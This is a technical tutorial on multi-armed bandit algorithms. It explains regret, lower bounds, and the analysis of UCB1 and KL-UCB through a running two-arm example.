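# Exploration and exploitation under partial feedback: UCB, Thompson sampling and EXP3 compared

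## What is the exploration–exploitation problem, and how is success measured?

A multi-armed bandit problem is a repeated choice among a fixed set of options, called arms, in which the decision-maker sees only the outcome of the option it picks. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces a row of them, each with its own unknown payout rate. The gambler can exploit what they already know by playing the machine that has paid best so far, or explore by playing one they have rarely tried. Exploring may uncover a better machine, but it usually earns less in the meantime. Clinical trials first motivated the problem, with treatments as arms and patients as rounds. Many modern examples come from websites that choose headlines, advertisements or page layouts.

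There are three main methods. Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) methods add an allowance for uncertainty to each arm's average reward and play the arm with the highest total. Thompson sampling starts from a prior belief about the arms and plays each arm with the current probability that it is the best. EXP3 picks arms at random using weights it updates after every round, and assumes only that rewards are bounded.

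### The protocol

A learner faces K arms for T rounds, and T is called the horizon. Each round t runs as follows.

1. The environment settles a reward $X_{i,t}$ between 0 and 1 for every arm i.
2. The learner picks an arm $A_t$, using its own past choices and rewards and perhaps some randomness.
3. The learner receives and sees $X_{A_t,t}$. The rewards of the other arms stay hidden.

The third step makes this bandit feedback. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) contrasts it with richer kinds of feedback. An investor who buys one stock in the morning can look up every stock's change in the evening, which is full feedback. A shop that makes a sale learns that the customer would also have bought at any lower price, which is partial feedback. A news site that shows one headline learns nothing about the clicks another would have drawn, which is bandit feedback. Under full feedback,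 the learner gets the same data whatever it chooses, so it has no reason to explore. Under bandit feedback, the data depend on which arm the learner chooses, so an early mistake can prevent it from collecting the evidence that would have corrected that mistake.

We use one small example throughout. Arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and arm B does so with probability 0.5; otherwise the reward is 0. The horizon is 10,000 rounds, and the learner knows neither probability. Playing A every time earns 6,000 on average, and playing B every time earns 5,000. Suppose that after 100 rounds the learner has played A 60 times with 36 successes and B 40 times with 18. The averages are 0.60 and 0.45. The standard error of the difference is about 0.10, so A leads by only one and a half standard errors, and it is not obvious how often the learner should still try B.

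### Environments and regret

In a stochastic environment, each arm $i$ has a fixed, unknown reward distribution with mean $\mu_i$, and each play of the arm draws a reward independently from that distribution. The example above is stochastic.

An adversarial environment may produce any sequence of bounded rewards. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, picture a rigged casino whose owner sets every machine's payout in every round. An oblivious adversary fixes all the payouts in advance, while an adaptive one may react to the gambler's past choices. The gambler has to randomise, because an owner who can predict the next choice can always put the money in a different machine.

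The Bayesian model is a stochastic environment in which the means are first drawn from a prior distribution that the learner knows, and then stay fixed for all T rounds.

Total reward is a poor measure of skill, since some environments are simply richer than others. Earning 5,500 would be mediocre in the running example and remarkable if both arms paid 0.5. The usual measure is therefore regret, the shortfall against the best single arm:

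$$R_T = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} X_{i,t} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} X_{A_t,t}.$$

This is a random quantity, and there are two ways to average it. Expected regret, $\mathbb{E}[R_T]$, compares the learner with whichever arm turned out best on the rewards that actually occurred. Pseudo-regret takes the maximum outside the expectation, so the comparison is with the arm that is best on average:

$$\bar R_T = \max_i \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} X_{i,t} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} X_{A_t,t}\right] \le \mathbb{E}[R_T].$$

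With two identical fair coins and 10,000 rounds, no choice is a mistake, so pseudo-regret is zero. But one coin will land heads more often than the other by luck, and expected regret is about 28. Such chance fluctuations grow like the square root of T, and as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out, they rule out logarithmic bounds on expected regret in general. Pseudo-regret does allow such bounds, and in work on stochastic bandits, "regret" usually means pseudo-regret.

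In a stochastic environment the formula also simplifies. Write $\mu^*$ for the highest mean, $\Delta_i = \mu^* - \mu_i$ for the gap of arm i, and $N_i(T)$ for the number of times the learner plays it. Then

$$\bar R_T = \sum_i \Delta_i \, \mathbb{E}[N_i(T)].$$

So regret is a count of plays of inferior arms, each weighted by how far the arm's average reward falls below the best arm's. In the 100-round record, the 40 plays of B contribute 40 × 0.1 = 4. The learner's 54 successes are 6 fewer than the 60 that A would have produced on average. Regret accounts for 4 of those 6, and the other 2 are bad luck.

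Regret is harder to interpret against an adaptive adversary, which can set rewards based on the learner's past choices. Regret compares the learner's total reward with what a single arm would have earned on the rewards as they were set, but the adversary might have set different rewards if the learner had played only that arm.

Bayesian regret, finally, averages pseudo-regret over environments drawn from a prior π:

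$$\mathrm{BR}_T(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \pi}\left[\bar R_T(\mu)\right].$$

A learner that always plays A has a regret of 0 in the running example and 1,000 in the mirror image, where B is the better arm. Its Bayesian regret is 500 under a prior that gives the two cases equal weight. If the prior gives the mirror image a weight of only 1 per cent, Bayesian regret drops to 10, although the learner's regret in that case is still 1,000.

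### Two simple rules and how they fail

The greedy rule plays each arm once, then always plays the arm with the highest average. In the running example, A's first play fails with probability 0.4 and B's first play succeeds with probability 0.5, so with probability 0.2 greedy starts with an average of 0 for A and 1 for B. B's average can fall later but never to 0, so the rule never plays A again. This case alone adds about 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 to expected regret, and the amount grows in proportion to T. Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021) note in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* that even with means as far apart as 0.9 and 0.1, greedy misses the better arm at least 1 per cent of the time.

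Greedy can fail even when it starts with several plays of each arm. With $N_0$ initial plays per arm, the chance that every play of the good arm fails shrinks exponentially, but greedy can abandon the good arm after a much milder run of bad luck. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, proved that when the gap is small compared with $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, the probability of never playing the good arm again is at least of order $1/\sqrt{N_0}$. Suppose the true means behind the 100-round record were reversed, with A at 0.5 and B at 0.6. Greedy would keep playing A, whose average would drift down from 0.60 towards 0.5, while B's average stayed at 0.45. Greedy would return to B only if A's average fell below 0.45, and the chance of that is below 3 per cent.

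In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) show exactly when this happens for problems with a finite list of possible reward models. After playing each arm once, greedy can get stuck forever if and only if the list contains a "decoy", a model in which an arm that is actually inferior keeps its true mean but is the best arm. In the running example, a model with A at 0.4 and B at 0.5 is a decoy, because a learner that plays only B sees the same data under this model as under the true one. If the learner knew that the two means sum to 1.1, it could rule out the decoy, because B's average alone would reveal A's mean.

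Jedor and colleagues found that the greedy algorithm beats UCB when there are many arms and comparatively few rounds, because it quickly finds one of many nearly optimal arms while UCB is still sampling every arm. But with a few arms and a long horizon, even some exploration may not be enough. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) studied a sequence of self-interested users who share their data and each control a few consecutive rounds. Each user has a reason to explore within those rounds, yet Bayesian regret still grows linearly over time.

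The obvious remedy is explore-then-commit: play each arm n times, then play the apparent winner for the rest of the horizon. With two arms and gap Δ, regret is

$$n\Delta + (T - 2n)\,\Delta \cdot P(\text{the worse arm looks better after exploration}).$$

The first term grows with n and the second falls. In the running example, a normal approximation gives regret of about 160 for n = 50, because the worse arm has the higher average in the trial roughly one time in six. For n = 300 regret is about 36, which is close to the minimum. For n = 1,000 it is 100, nearly all of it from exploration that the learner no longer needed.

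Playing each arm 300 times is the right amount of exploration only for a gap near 0.1, and the learner does not know the gap. If the arms had mean rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, the same exploration would add 120 to the regret, while 25 plays of each arm would have kept total regret to about 12. If the gap were 0.02, the learner would commit to the wrong arm in nearly a third of runs.

Slivkins derives the regret achievable when the number of exploratory plays per arm, n, is chosen from T alone. After n plays of each of two arms, the averages are accurate to within about $\sqrt{\log T / n}$, so committing to the wrong arm adds regret of at most that order per round. Balancing n against $T\sqrt{\log T / n}$ gives n of order $T^{2/3}(\log T)^{1/3}$, and regret of the same order. For T = 10,000 this suggests about 970 plays of each arm, and regret of about 97 in the running example. The epsilon-greedy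 rule, which explores at random with a probability that declines over time, reaches the same rate without requiring T in advance. Both rules are flawed because their exploration schedules do not depend on the observed rewards.

Letting the data decide when to stop exploring helps, but committing still has a price. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, measured it for two arms with normally distributed rewards of variance 1. Over long horizons the best achievable regret is $c \log T/\Delta$, with these values of c:

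| Rule | Gap known | Gap unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of exploratory plays, then commit | 4 | logarithmic regret impossible |
| Explore until the data suffice, then commit | 1 | 4 |
| Mix exploration and exploitation throughout | 1/2 | 2 |

Committing to one option doubles regret, even with the best rule for when to stop exploring, because the learner cannot switch if later observations are worse than expected. This result depends on exploration following a fixed pattern, such as strict alternation. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) explains that if exploration could follow any rule, a method that never committed would also count as explore-then-commit, and the penalty would vanish.

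### Two senses of "Bayesian" and "frequentist"

In the bandit literature, "Bayesian" and "frequentist" can describe either how an algorithm is designed or how it is judged, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Thompson sampling is Bayesian in design because it chooses arms using a posterior distribution over their means, which it updates. UCB is frequentist in design because it relies on confidence intervals that need no prior. A Bayesian guarantee is a bound on Bayesian regret, which is averaged over a prior. A frequentist guarantee is a bound that holds for every environment in a stated class. Frequentist bounds that depend on the gaps typically grow like log T, while those that hold whatever the gaps are typically grow like the square root of T. Lower bounds show how far these rates can be improved.

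"Tools and objectives can be separated," Kaufmann (2016) writes in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*. One can run Thompson sampling with a uniform prior on the running example and measure its regret at means of exactly 0.6 and 0.5, even though nobody drew those means from a uniform distribution. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, point to regret bounds of both kinds for Thompson sampling. Bayesian regret can also be measured for UCB, which uses no prior. Jedor and colleagues reported it when they compared UCB with greedy on arms whose means they drew from a uniform distribution.

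Some methods also combine the two traditions in their design. Kaufmann analysed Bayes-UCB, which replaces the upper end of a confidence interval with a high quantile of the posterior, and proved that it attains the best possible long-run frequentist regret for a broad family of reward distributions. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives near-optimal frequentist guarantees for another Bayesian design. EXP3 uses neither a posterior nor a confidence interval, and its standard guarantee covers every bounded reward sequence. In the worst case, regret in this setting coincides with Bayesian regret, although the two look very different.

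### Origins

William R. Thompson proposed the first bandit algorithm, a Bayesian method for assigning treatments to patients, in 1933. Robbins introduced the modern formulation in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952). He asked how to choose which of two coins of unknown bias to toss each time when every head pays a dollar. The first rule he examined was to stay with a coin after heads and switch after tails. This rule loses at most 17.2 cents per toss, but the loss per toss does not shrink over time. In the running example, the total loss would be about 444 over 10,000 rounds.

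Robbins then described a rule whose loss per toss does tend to zero. It is greedy except at increasingly rare, prearranged rounds, when it must toss a particular coin. He left open which rule has the smallest worst-case loss. Accounts differ on who introduced regret. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) credits Robbins's 1952 paper, while Qu and colleagues credit Lai and Robbins in 1985. Robbins did not use the term in 1952, but what he called the loss "due to ignorance of the true state of affairs" is regret per round.

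Tze Leung Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that the smallest possible regret in stochastic problems grows like log T, and they introduced upper confidence bounds to achieve it. Two 2002 papers by Peter Auer and co-authors shaped much of the later work. One gave a simple UCB algorithm with guarantees at every finite horizon, and the other, the source of EXP3, treated rewards that follow no distribution. According to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, Alfredo Baños had already posed an equivalent problem in a 1968 game theory paper on playing an unknown game repeatedly. Thompson's method, the oldest of the three, stayed obscure until experiments around 2010 showed that it often matched or beat UCB.

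## How small can regret be?

Two lower bounds limit how far any learner can reduce regret. The Lai–Robbins bound shows that regret on a fixed stochastic problem must grow at least in proportion to log T as the horizon T lengthens. The worst-case bound shows that, for a fixed horizon, every learner suffers regret of order at least $\sqrt{KT}$ on some problem with K arms. Both bounds hold because a learner that has rarely played an arm cannot rule out that this arm is the best one.

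### How much one play reveals

Suppose a learner wants to know whether arm B succeeds with probability 0.5 or 0.6. A success is 0.5/0.6 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, and a failure is 0.5/0.4 times as likely. The likelihood ratio is the product of these ratios over all plays of B, so its logarithm is a sum in which each success adds ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.182 and each failure adds ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223. In the 100-round record, B had 18 successes and 22 failures, so the sum is 1.63, and the data favour 0.5 over 0.6 by a factor of about 5.

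The average amount that one play adds, when the true probability is p and the alternative is q, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q) = p\,\bigl[\ln p - \ln q\bigr] + (1-p)\,\bigl[\ln(1-p) - \ln(1-q)\bigr].$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. For other kinds of reward, it is the average logarithm of the ratio of the two probability densities. For normally distributed rewards with variance σ², it equals the squared difference in means divided by 2σ².

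In the running example, kl(0.5, 0.6) is about 0.0204. The likelihood ratio is typically about 8 to 1 after 100 plays of B and reaches 10,000 to 1 after about 450. Near 0.5 the divergence is roughly twice the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of plays needed for the same certainty.

### The Lai–Robbins bound

A learner that always plays A has no regret in the running example, so no useful lower bound can cover every learner. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, considered only learners that do reasonably well on every problem in a given class. In today's terminology, a learner is consistent if its regret on each of these problems grows more slowly than $T^a$ for every a > 0. A learner that always plays A is not consistent, because its regret in the mirror image is 0.1T. Lai and Robbins themselves called a learner consistent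 if its average reward per round tends to the best mean, a weaker property that Robbins's 1952 rule already had.

The proof considers a consistent learner on the running example, where A has a mean reward of 0.6 and B has a mean reward of 0.5. It compares this problem with a nearly identical one in which B is the better arm.

1. Construct a twin problem in which A stays at 0.6 but B pays with probability q, slightly above 0.6.
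2. In the twin, A is the inferior arm, so for large T the learner plays it fewer than $T^a$ times on average. Playing B only a few times would mean playing A in nearly all T rounds. The probability of this is therefore at most about $T^a/T = T^{a-1}$.
3. Compare how likely a complete record of choices and rewards is in each problem. A's rewards have the same distribution in both, and the learner follows the same rule in both, so the likelihood ratio depends only on B's rewards. If the original problem is the true one, the logarithm of this ratio is close to n kl(0.5, q) after n plays of B.
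4. Suppose the learner has played B fewer than (1 − δ) ln T / kl(0.5, q) times, for some small δ > 0. By the law of large numbers, the log-likelihood ratio is then almost certainly below (1 − δ/2) ln T. Such a record is at most $T^{1-\delta/2}$ times as likely in the original problem as in the twin.
5. Multiply the two factors. In the original problem, the probability of so few plays of B is at most about $T^{1-\delta/2} \times T^{a-1} = T^{a-\delta/2}$, which tends to zero if a is below δ/2. Letting δ shrink to zero and q fall to 0.6 shows that the learner must play B about ln T / kl(0.5, 0.6) times.

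The logarithm arises because neglecting B in the twin adds regret proportional to T. The learner must therefore keep the probability of doing so down to about 1/T, which means it needs evidence of about T to 1 before it can safely stop playing B.

Each play of an inferior arm costs its gap, so the bound for K arms with yes-or-no rewards is

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{\bar R_T}{\ln T} \ge C, \qquad C = \sum_{i:\,\mu_i \ne \mu^*} \frac{\mu^* - \mu_i}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_i,\mu^*)}.$$

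In the running example, C is 0.1/0.0204, or about 4.9, so regret grows at least as fast as 4.9 ln T. At T = 10,000 this leading term is about 45, or about 450 plays of B. Lai and Robbins also constructed rules that attain the bound for several families of distributions, so 4.9 is the best possible long-run constant.

This constant depends on the arms' success probabilities as well as the gap between them. With arms at 0.9 and 0.8, the gap is still 0.1 but the constant drops to about 2.3, because rewards vary less when success is nearly certain, so each play gives more information.

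The bound also depends on what the learner knows in advance. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) gives a short proof of a more general version, in which the twin must come from the set of reward distributions the learner considers possible. If no distribution in that set has a mean above $\mu^*$, there is no twin and the bound disappears. A learner that knows the best arm's mean in advance can keep its regret below a fixed limit however long it plays.

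### Why 45 is not a minimum at 10,000 rounds

The Lai–Robbins bound describes the limit as T grows, and regret can be below its leading term at any particular horizon. In the running example, explore-then-commit with 300 plays of each arm has regret of about 36, while the leading term is 45. The bound does not apply to this rule, which is not consistent because its regret eventually grows in proportion to T when the amount of exploration is fixed. Even a consistent learner can stay below the leading term for a long time.

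Garivier and colleagues divide the growth of regret into three phases. Regret rises almost linearly while the learner has too few observations to tell the arms apart, then goes through a transition, and finally grows logarithmically. For arms with mean rewards of 0.5 and 0.49, they prove that the worse arm gets at least a quarter of the plays during the first 625 rounds. This holds for any learner that gives the best arm at least an equal share of the plays on every problem in the class. In their simulations of Thompson sampling, the linear phase appeared to last even longer.

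They also derive a version of the bound with explicit correction terms. The main correction to the number of plays grows only like ln ln T, but with two arms it is large enough that the bound is positive only after about 20 trillion rounds. That figure partly reflects slack in the proof, but simulations show the same effect. In one with six arms, whose success rates ranged from 0.005 to 0.05, the regret of Thompson sampling stayed well below the Lai–Robbins line.

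### The worst case at a fixed horizon

A different benchmark fixes T and asks how much regret the hardest problem can force. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that for every learner, every horizon and every number of arms K ≥ 2, some problem causes expected regret of at least

$$\tfrac{1}{20}\min\{\sqrt{KT},\,T\}.$$

The hard problems are stochastic and very simple. Suppose K arms each give a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The learner has only T plays, so at least one arm receives T/K or fewer on average. Now suppose that arm's mean is higher by a small amount ε. After T/K plays, the standard error of its average reward is $\tfrac12\sqrt{K/T}$. If ε is no larger than this, the learner can hardly detect the change, so it keeps playing the other arms in a large share of rounds and loses an average of ε each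 time.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi use KL divergence to make this argument precise. For small ε, their bound on the worst regret over the K possible positions of the better arm is approximately

$$\varepsilon T\left(1-\frac1K-\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{T}{K}}\right).$$

The factor εT is the loss from choosing wrongly in every round, and the bracket is the share of rounds in which the learner cannot avoid a wrong choice. As ε grows, each wrong choice adds more loss, but this share falls. The product is largest when $ε = \frac{1}{2}(1-1/K)\sqrt{K/T}$, and with two arms the maximum is $\sqrt{KT}/16$.

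This is why gaps of order $\sqrt{K/T}$ are the hardest. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, $\sqrt{K/T}$ is about 0.014. If the gap is only 0.001, a learner that plays the worse arm every time has a regret of only 10. If the gap is 0.1, the learner can identify the better arm fairly quickly. At a gap of 0.02, exploring each arm 300 times before committing gives a regret of about 65, nearly twice what the same strategy gives at a gap of 0.1.

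The hardest gap would be different if the learner wanted to minimise the number of wrong choices instead of the reward lost. Kulkarni and Lugosi (1997), in *Minimax Lower Bounds for the Two-Armed Bandit Problem*, proved that for any rule and any horizon, some pair of arms with yes-or-no rewards makes the rule play the worse arm almost half the time. In the worst case, then, no rule chooses much better than random guessing, but the gap is so small that the mistakes lose very little reward.

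In the running example, $\sqrt{KT}$ is about 141, so the factor of 1/20 makes the guaranteed minimum about 7. *Batch Data Processing and Gaussian Two-Armed Bandit* (2017) gives a sharper result for two yes-or-no arms. Over long horizons, the smallest achievable worst-case regret lies between 0.612 and 0.752 times $\sqrt{T/4}$, which is between 31 and 38 for T = 10,000. The worst case at that horizon has a gap of about 0.019, with both means near 0.5. Some rule therefore keeps regret to about 38 or less on every pair of yes-or-no arms, including the running example, which is another reason 45 cannot be a minimum at this horizon.

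The worst-case bound also applies to adversarial environments, because an adversary can imitate a stochastic one by drawing all the rewards at random before play begins. If a learner's expected regret is at least 7 on average over these random sequences, at least one particular sequence must cause expected regret of 7 or more. An adversary can choose that sequence directly. (A separate lower bound, which matters for EXP3, concerns guarantees that must hold with high probability against an adaptive adversary.)

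Auer and colleagues' lower bound also shows how much regret increases when the learner sees only one reward per round. With full feedback, regret grows as $\sqrt{T \ln K}$, so the number of arms matters much less. With 100 arms, $\sqrt{KT}$ is nearly five times as large. The regret bounds for their own algorithms exceeded the lower bound by a logarithmic factor, and they left open whether a better algorithm could remove it. Audibert and Bubeck removed it in 2009, which established $\sqrt{KT}$ as the correct order. They also modified a UCB rule to reach this order on stochastic problems while keeping logarithmic regret on each fixed problem. Further limits apply when the environment may be either stochastic or adversarial.

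### Why log T and √T do not conflict

The problems used to prove the $\sqrt{KT}$ bound are stochastic, so regret can grow at this rate even without an adversary. Auer and colleagues explain that this bound differs from the logarithmic one because of the order in which the problem and the horizon are chosen. Lai and Robbins fix the reward distributions and then let $T$ grow, whereas the worst-case bound is for the hardest distributions at a fixed $T$, so the problem can change with the horizon.

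For two yes-or-no arms the two benchmarks compare as follows.

| Horizon T | Leading term for means 0.6 and 0.5 | Hardest gap at this horizon | Smallest achievable worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 45 | 0.019 | 31 to 38 |
| 1,000,000 | 68 | 0.0019 | 306 to 376 |
| 100,000,000 | 90 | 0.00019 | 3,060 to 3,760 |

Each time the horizon grows 100-fold, the leading term for the fixed problem rises by about 23, while the worst-case regret grows tenfold. The hardest gap shrinks tenfold, so each row has a new hardest problem. A gap of 0.019 is close to the worst possible at 10,000 rounds, but a good learner has plenty of time to detect it over 100 million rounds.

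The Lai–Robbins leading term is also uninformative about regret when the gap is too small for the horizon. With means near 0.5, a gap of 0.01 and T = 10,000, the term is about 460, yet playing the worse arm in every round gives a regret of only 100.

Neither benchmark allows a learner to specialise in one problem for free. In the running example, every play of B adds to regret, so it is tempting to play B as little as possible. But those plays are also what protects the learner if B is actually better. The inequality behind Garivier and colleagues' proof measures this trade-off at any finite horizon. Take a twin in which A stays at 0.6 and B pays with probability 0.7, and write $\mathbb{E}'$ for averages in the twin. Every learner satisfies

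$$\mathbb{E}[N_B(T)]\;\mathrm{kl}(0.5,0.7) \;\ge\; \mathrm{kl}\!\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_B(T)]}{T},\,\frac{\mathbb{E}'[N_B(T)]}{T}\right).$$

The left-hand side is the average evidence that the learner collects about B in the original problem. The right-hand side measures how differently the learner behaves in the two problems, so a learner that collects little evidence must behave similarly in both. For T = 10,000, a learner that plays B only 10 times on average in the original problem has a regret of 1 in that problem, but at least 415 in the twin. With 30 plays of B, the minimum regret in the twin falls to about 71, and with 50 plays to about 12. Roughly every eight additional plays of B halve this minimum and add 0.8 to the regret in the original problem.

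## How does an upper-confidence-bound method choose?

UCB methods give each arm an index, the highest mean reward that the arm could plausibly have given its results so far, and play the arm with the highest index. An arm's index can be high because its past rewards were high or because the learner has rarely tried it, so this rule combines exploitation and exploration.

### Optimism in the face of uncertainty

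The index follows the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe this as identifying all the environments consistent with the data, then acting as if the most favourable one were the true one. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this view of the arms "optimistic, yet statistically plausible".

Optimism works because its mistakes correct themselves. If the arm with the highest index is the best, playing it adds no regret. If it is not, each play adds data that narrows the range of plausible means, and the index falls towards the arm's true mean. The greedy rule has no such correction, since an arm with an unluckily low average gets no further plays. A pessimistic rule, which plays the arm with the highest lower confidence bound, also tends to get stuck, because each play narrows the range and so usually raises the lower bound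 of the arm the learner is already playing.

The principle suits bandit feedback. An optimistic learner can do badly in problems where one arm's reward also reveals something about the others, because it never plays an arm already shown to be poor, even when that arm would be the most informative.

### Building the index from Hoeffding's inequality

Lai and Robbins's 1985 index depended on the entire sequence of an arm's rewards and was generally hard to compute. Rajeev Agrawal showed in 1995 that an index can be computed from just the arm's total reward. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) turned his approach into UCB1, now the standard version.

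UCB1 rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from the true mean. If $\hat\mu$ is the average of n independent rewards between 0 and 1 with mean μ, then for any a > 0

$$P(\hat\mu \le \mu - a) \le e^{-2na^2},$$

and the same limit applies to $\hat\mu \ge \mu + a$. To get an index, choose an acceptable probability of error and solve for a. UCB1 accepts an error probability of $t^{-4}$ after t rounds, which gives $a = \sqrt{2\ln t/n}$. After playing each arm once, the learner always plays the arm with the highest value of

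$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times it has played arm i. The second term is the exploration bonus. It halves when the number of plays quadruples, and it creeps upwards while the learner plays other arms.

In the 100-round record, A has an average of 0.60 from 60 plays and a bonus of 0.39, so its index is about 0.99. B has an average of 0.45 from 40 plays and a bonus of 0.48, so its index is about 0.93. UCB1 therefore plays A. If A succeeds, its index rises from 0.992 to 0.996, and if it fails, the index falls to 0.979. B's index rises by 0.0005 in either case, because t has grown. A still has the higher index after the next play, but five failures in a row would put B ahead. If A instead kept succeeding 60 per cent of the time, UCB1 would switch to B after about 24 more plays of A.

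As Koolen (2025) notes in *Machine Learning Theory 2025*, past choices and rewards fully determine UCB's next arm, provided that a fixed rule breaks ties. This determinism is harmless when rewards come from fixed distributions, but it lets an adversary predict every choice.

### Why UCB1's regret is logarithmic

The proof bounds how often UCB1 can play an inferior arm. Suppose UCB1 plays an arm with mean $\mu_i$ and gap Δ after n earlier plays of that arm. Then at least one of three conditions must hold.

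1. The best arm's index is no higher than its true mean.
2. The inferior arm's average exceeds its true mean by at least its bonus.
3. Twice the inferior arm's bonus exceeds Δ.

If all three were false, the inferior arm's index would be below $\mu_i$ plus twice its bonus, and so below $\mu_i + \Delta = \mu^*$. The best arm's index would be above $\mu^*$, so UCB1 would have played the best arm.

The third condition requires $2\sqrt{2\ln t/n} > \Delta$, or $n < 8\ln t/\Delta^2$. It can account for at most $8\ln T/\Delta^2$ plays, rounded up.

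The first two conditions are failures of a confidence bound. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't directly bound their probability, because it applies to a number of plays fixed in advance, and here that number depends on the rewards. Slivkins gives the example of a learner that plays an arm twice and plays it a third time only if both rewards were 0. Whenever this arm has been played three times, its average reward must be low. We can solve this problem by imagining each arm's rewards written on a tape before play begins, with each play reading the next cell. Hoeffding's inequality holds for the first s cells, for every s, so the proof adds up the error probabilities over all possible numbers of plays.

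In round t there are at most $t^2$ combinations of play counts for the two arms, and each has an error probability of at most $2t^{-4}$. The total for the round is at most $2/t^2$, and the sum of this over all rounds, however many there are, is at most π²/3, or about 3.3. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}[N_i(T)] \le \frac{8\ln T}{\Delta_i^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}, \qquad \bar R_T \le \sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{8\ln T}{\Delta_i} + \left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_i \Delta_i.$$

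The bound holds at every horizon, and the algorithm does not require the horizon or the gaps as inputs. Krishnamurthy (2025) shows in *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* that the proofs for several other optimistic methods have the same structure. Each proof uses a probabilistic argument once, to establish that the confidence bounds hold, and the rest is a deterministic argument about shrinking bonuses.

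### What the bound promises and what the algorithm does

In the running example, the bound is 8 × 9.21/0.1 plus a constant of 0.4, or about 737. The Lai–Robbins benchmark is 45, and a learner that played B in every round would have a regret of 1,000. The bound is only slightly better than this worst possible result. Before about round 7,100, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds the regret of always playing B.

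UCB1 does far better than this bound. The proof allows for B's average to sit a full bonus above its true mean, which hardly ever happens for long. When the average is close to the mean, B stops getting plays once a single bonus no longer covers the gap, which cuts the limit from about 7,370 plays to 1,840. A more careful proof by Garivier and Cappé confirms this for the same algorithm over long horizons, giving a regret bound with a leading term of 2 ln T/Δ, or 184. Even that figure ignores A's bonus, which raises the index B has to beat. If both averages equalled their true means, the two indices would be level at 10,000 rounds after about 880 plays of B, for a regret of about 88.

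UCB1 makes the same choices in all three calculations. The figure of 737 is an upper bound for every pair of reward distributions between 0 and 1 whose means differ by 0.1, but it poorly predicts the result for any particular pair. Ranking algorithms by their proven bounds can therefore mislead, since a high bound may reflect a crude proof.

Part of the excess comes from the algorithm, because UCB1's bonus is larger than necessary. Its analysis adds up errors over pairs of play counts, which is unnecessary because each arm's errors can be counted separately. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses the smaller bonus $\sqrt{3\ln t/(2n)}$, for which the same argument gives a bound of about 553 in the running example. *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* (Garivier and Cappé, 2011) reduces the bonus further, to $\sqrt{(\ln t + 3\ln\ln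 t)/(2n)}$. The leading term of the bound is then ln T/(2Δ), or 46 in the running example, but the full bound also has lower-order terms that can be large at 10,000 rounds.

### A bound that does not depend on the gaps

Dividing by the gap makes the logarithmic bound useless for arms with tiny gaps, but these arms can do little harm. Slivkins uses this to derive a bound that holds whatever the gaps. Choose a threshold ε. Arms with gaps up to ε lose at most εT in total, and each of the others loses at most about 8 ln T/ε. Leaving out the small constant,

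$$\bar R_T \le \varepsilon T + \frac{8K\ln T}{\varepsilon}.$$

The two terms are equal at $\varepsilon = \sqrt{8K\ln T/T}$, which gives $\bar R_T \le 2\sqrt{8KT\ln T}$. This bound exceeds the worst-case lower bound of order $\sqrt{KT}$ by a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln T}$.

With two arms, only one is inferior, and the regret from choosing it is at most the smaller of ΔT and roughly 8 ln T/Δ. At 10,000 rounds, this bound is largest, at about 858, when the gap Δ is about 0.086. For yes-or-no rewards over the same number of rounds, some rule keeps worst-case regret to 38 or less, so the guarantee is loose here too.

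### KL-UCB: matching the Lai–Robbins constant

Hoeffding's inequality allows for rewards that vary as much as the tosses of a fair coin. An arm that succeeds 1 per cent of the time varies much less, so its average is more accurate than UCB1 assumes. KL-UCB replaces the bonus with a direct measure of evidence. Its index is the largest q that satisfies

$$n_i\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_i, q) \le \ln t + 3\ln\ln t.$$

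For yes-or-no rewards, the left-hand side is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the observed average and q. The index is therefore the highest success probability that the data have not yet ruled out at odds of roughly t to 1. By the Lai–Robbins argument, a learner needs this much evidence before it can safely neglect an arm. Once A's index has settled near 0.6, the learner keeps playing B until $n\,\mathrm{kl}(0.5,0.6)$ reaches about ln T. Garivier and Cappé proved that KL-UCB attains the Lai–Robbins constant for yes-or-no rewards.

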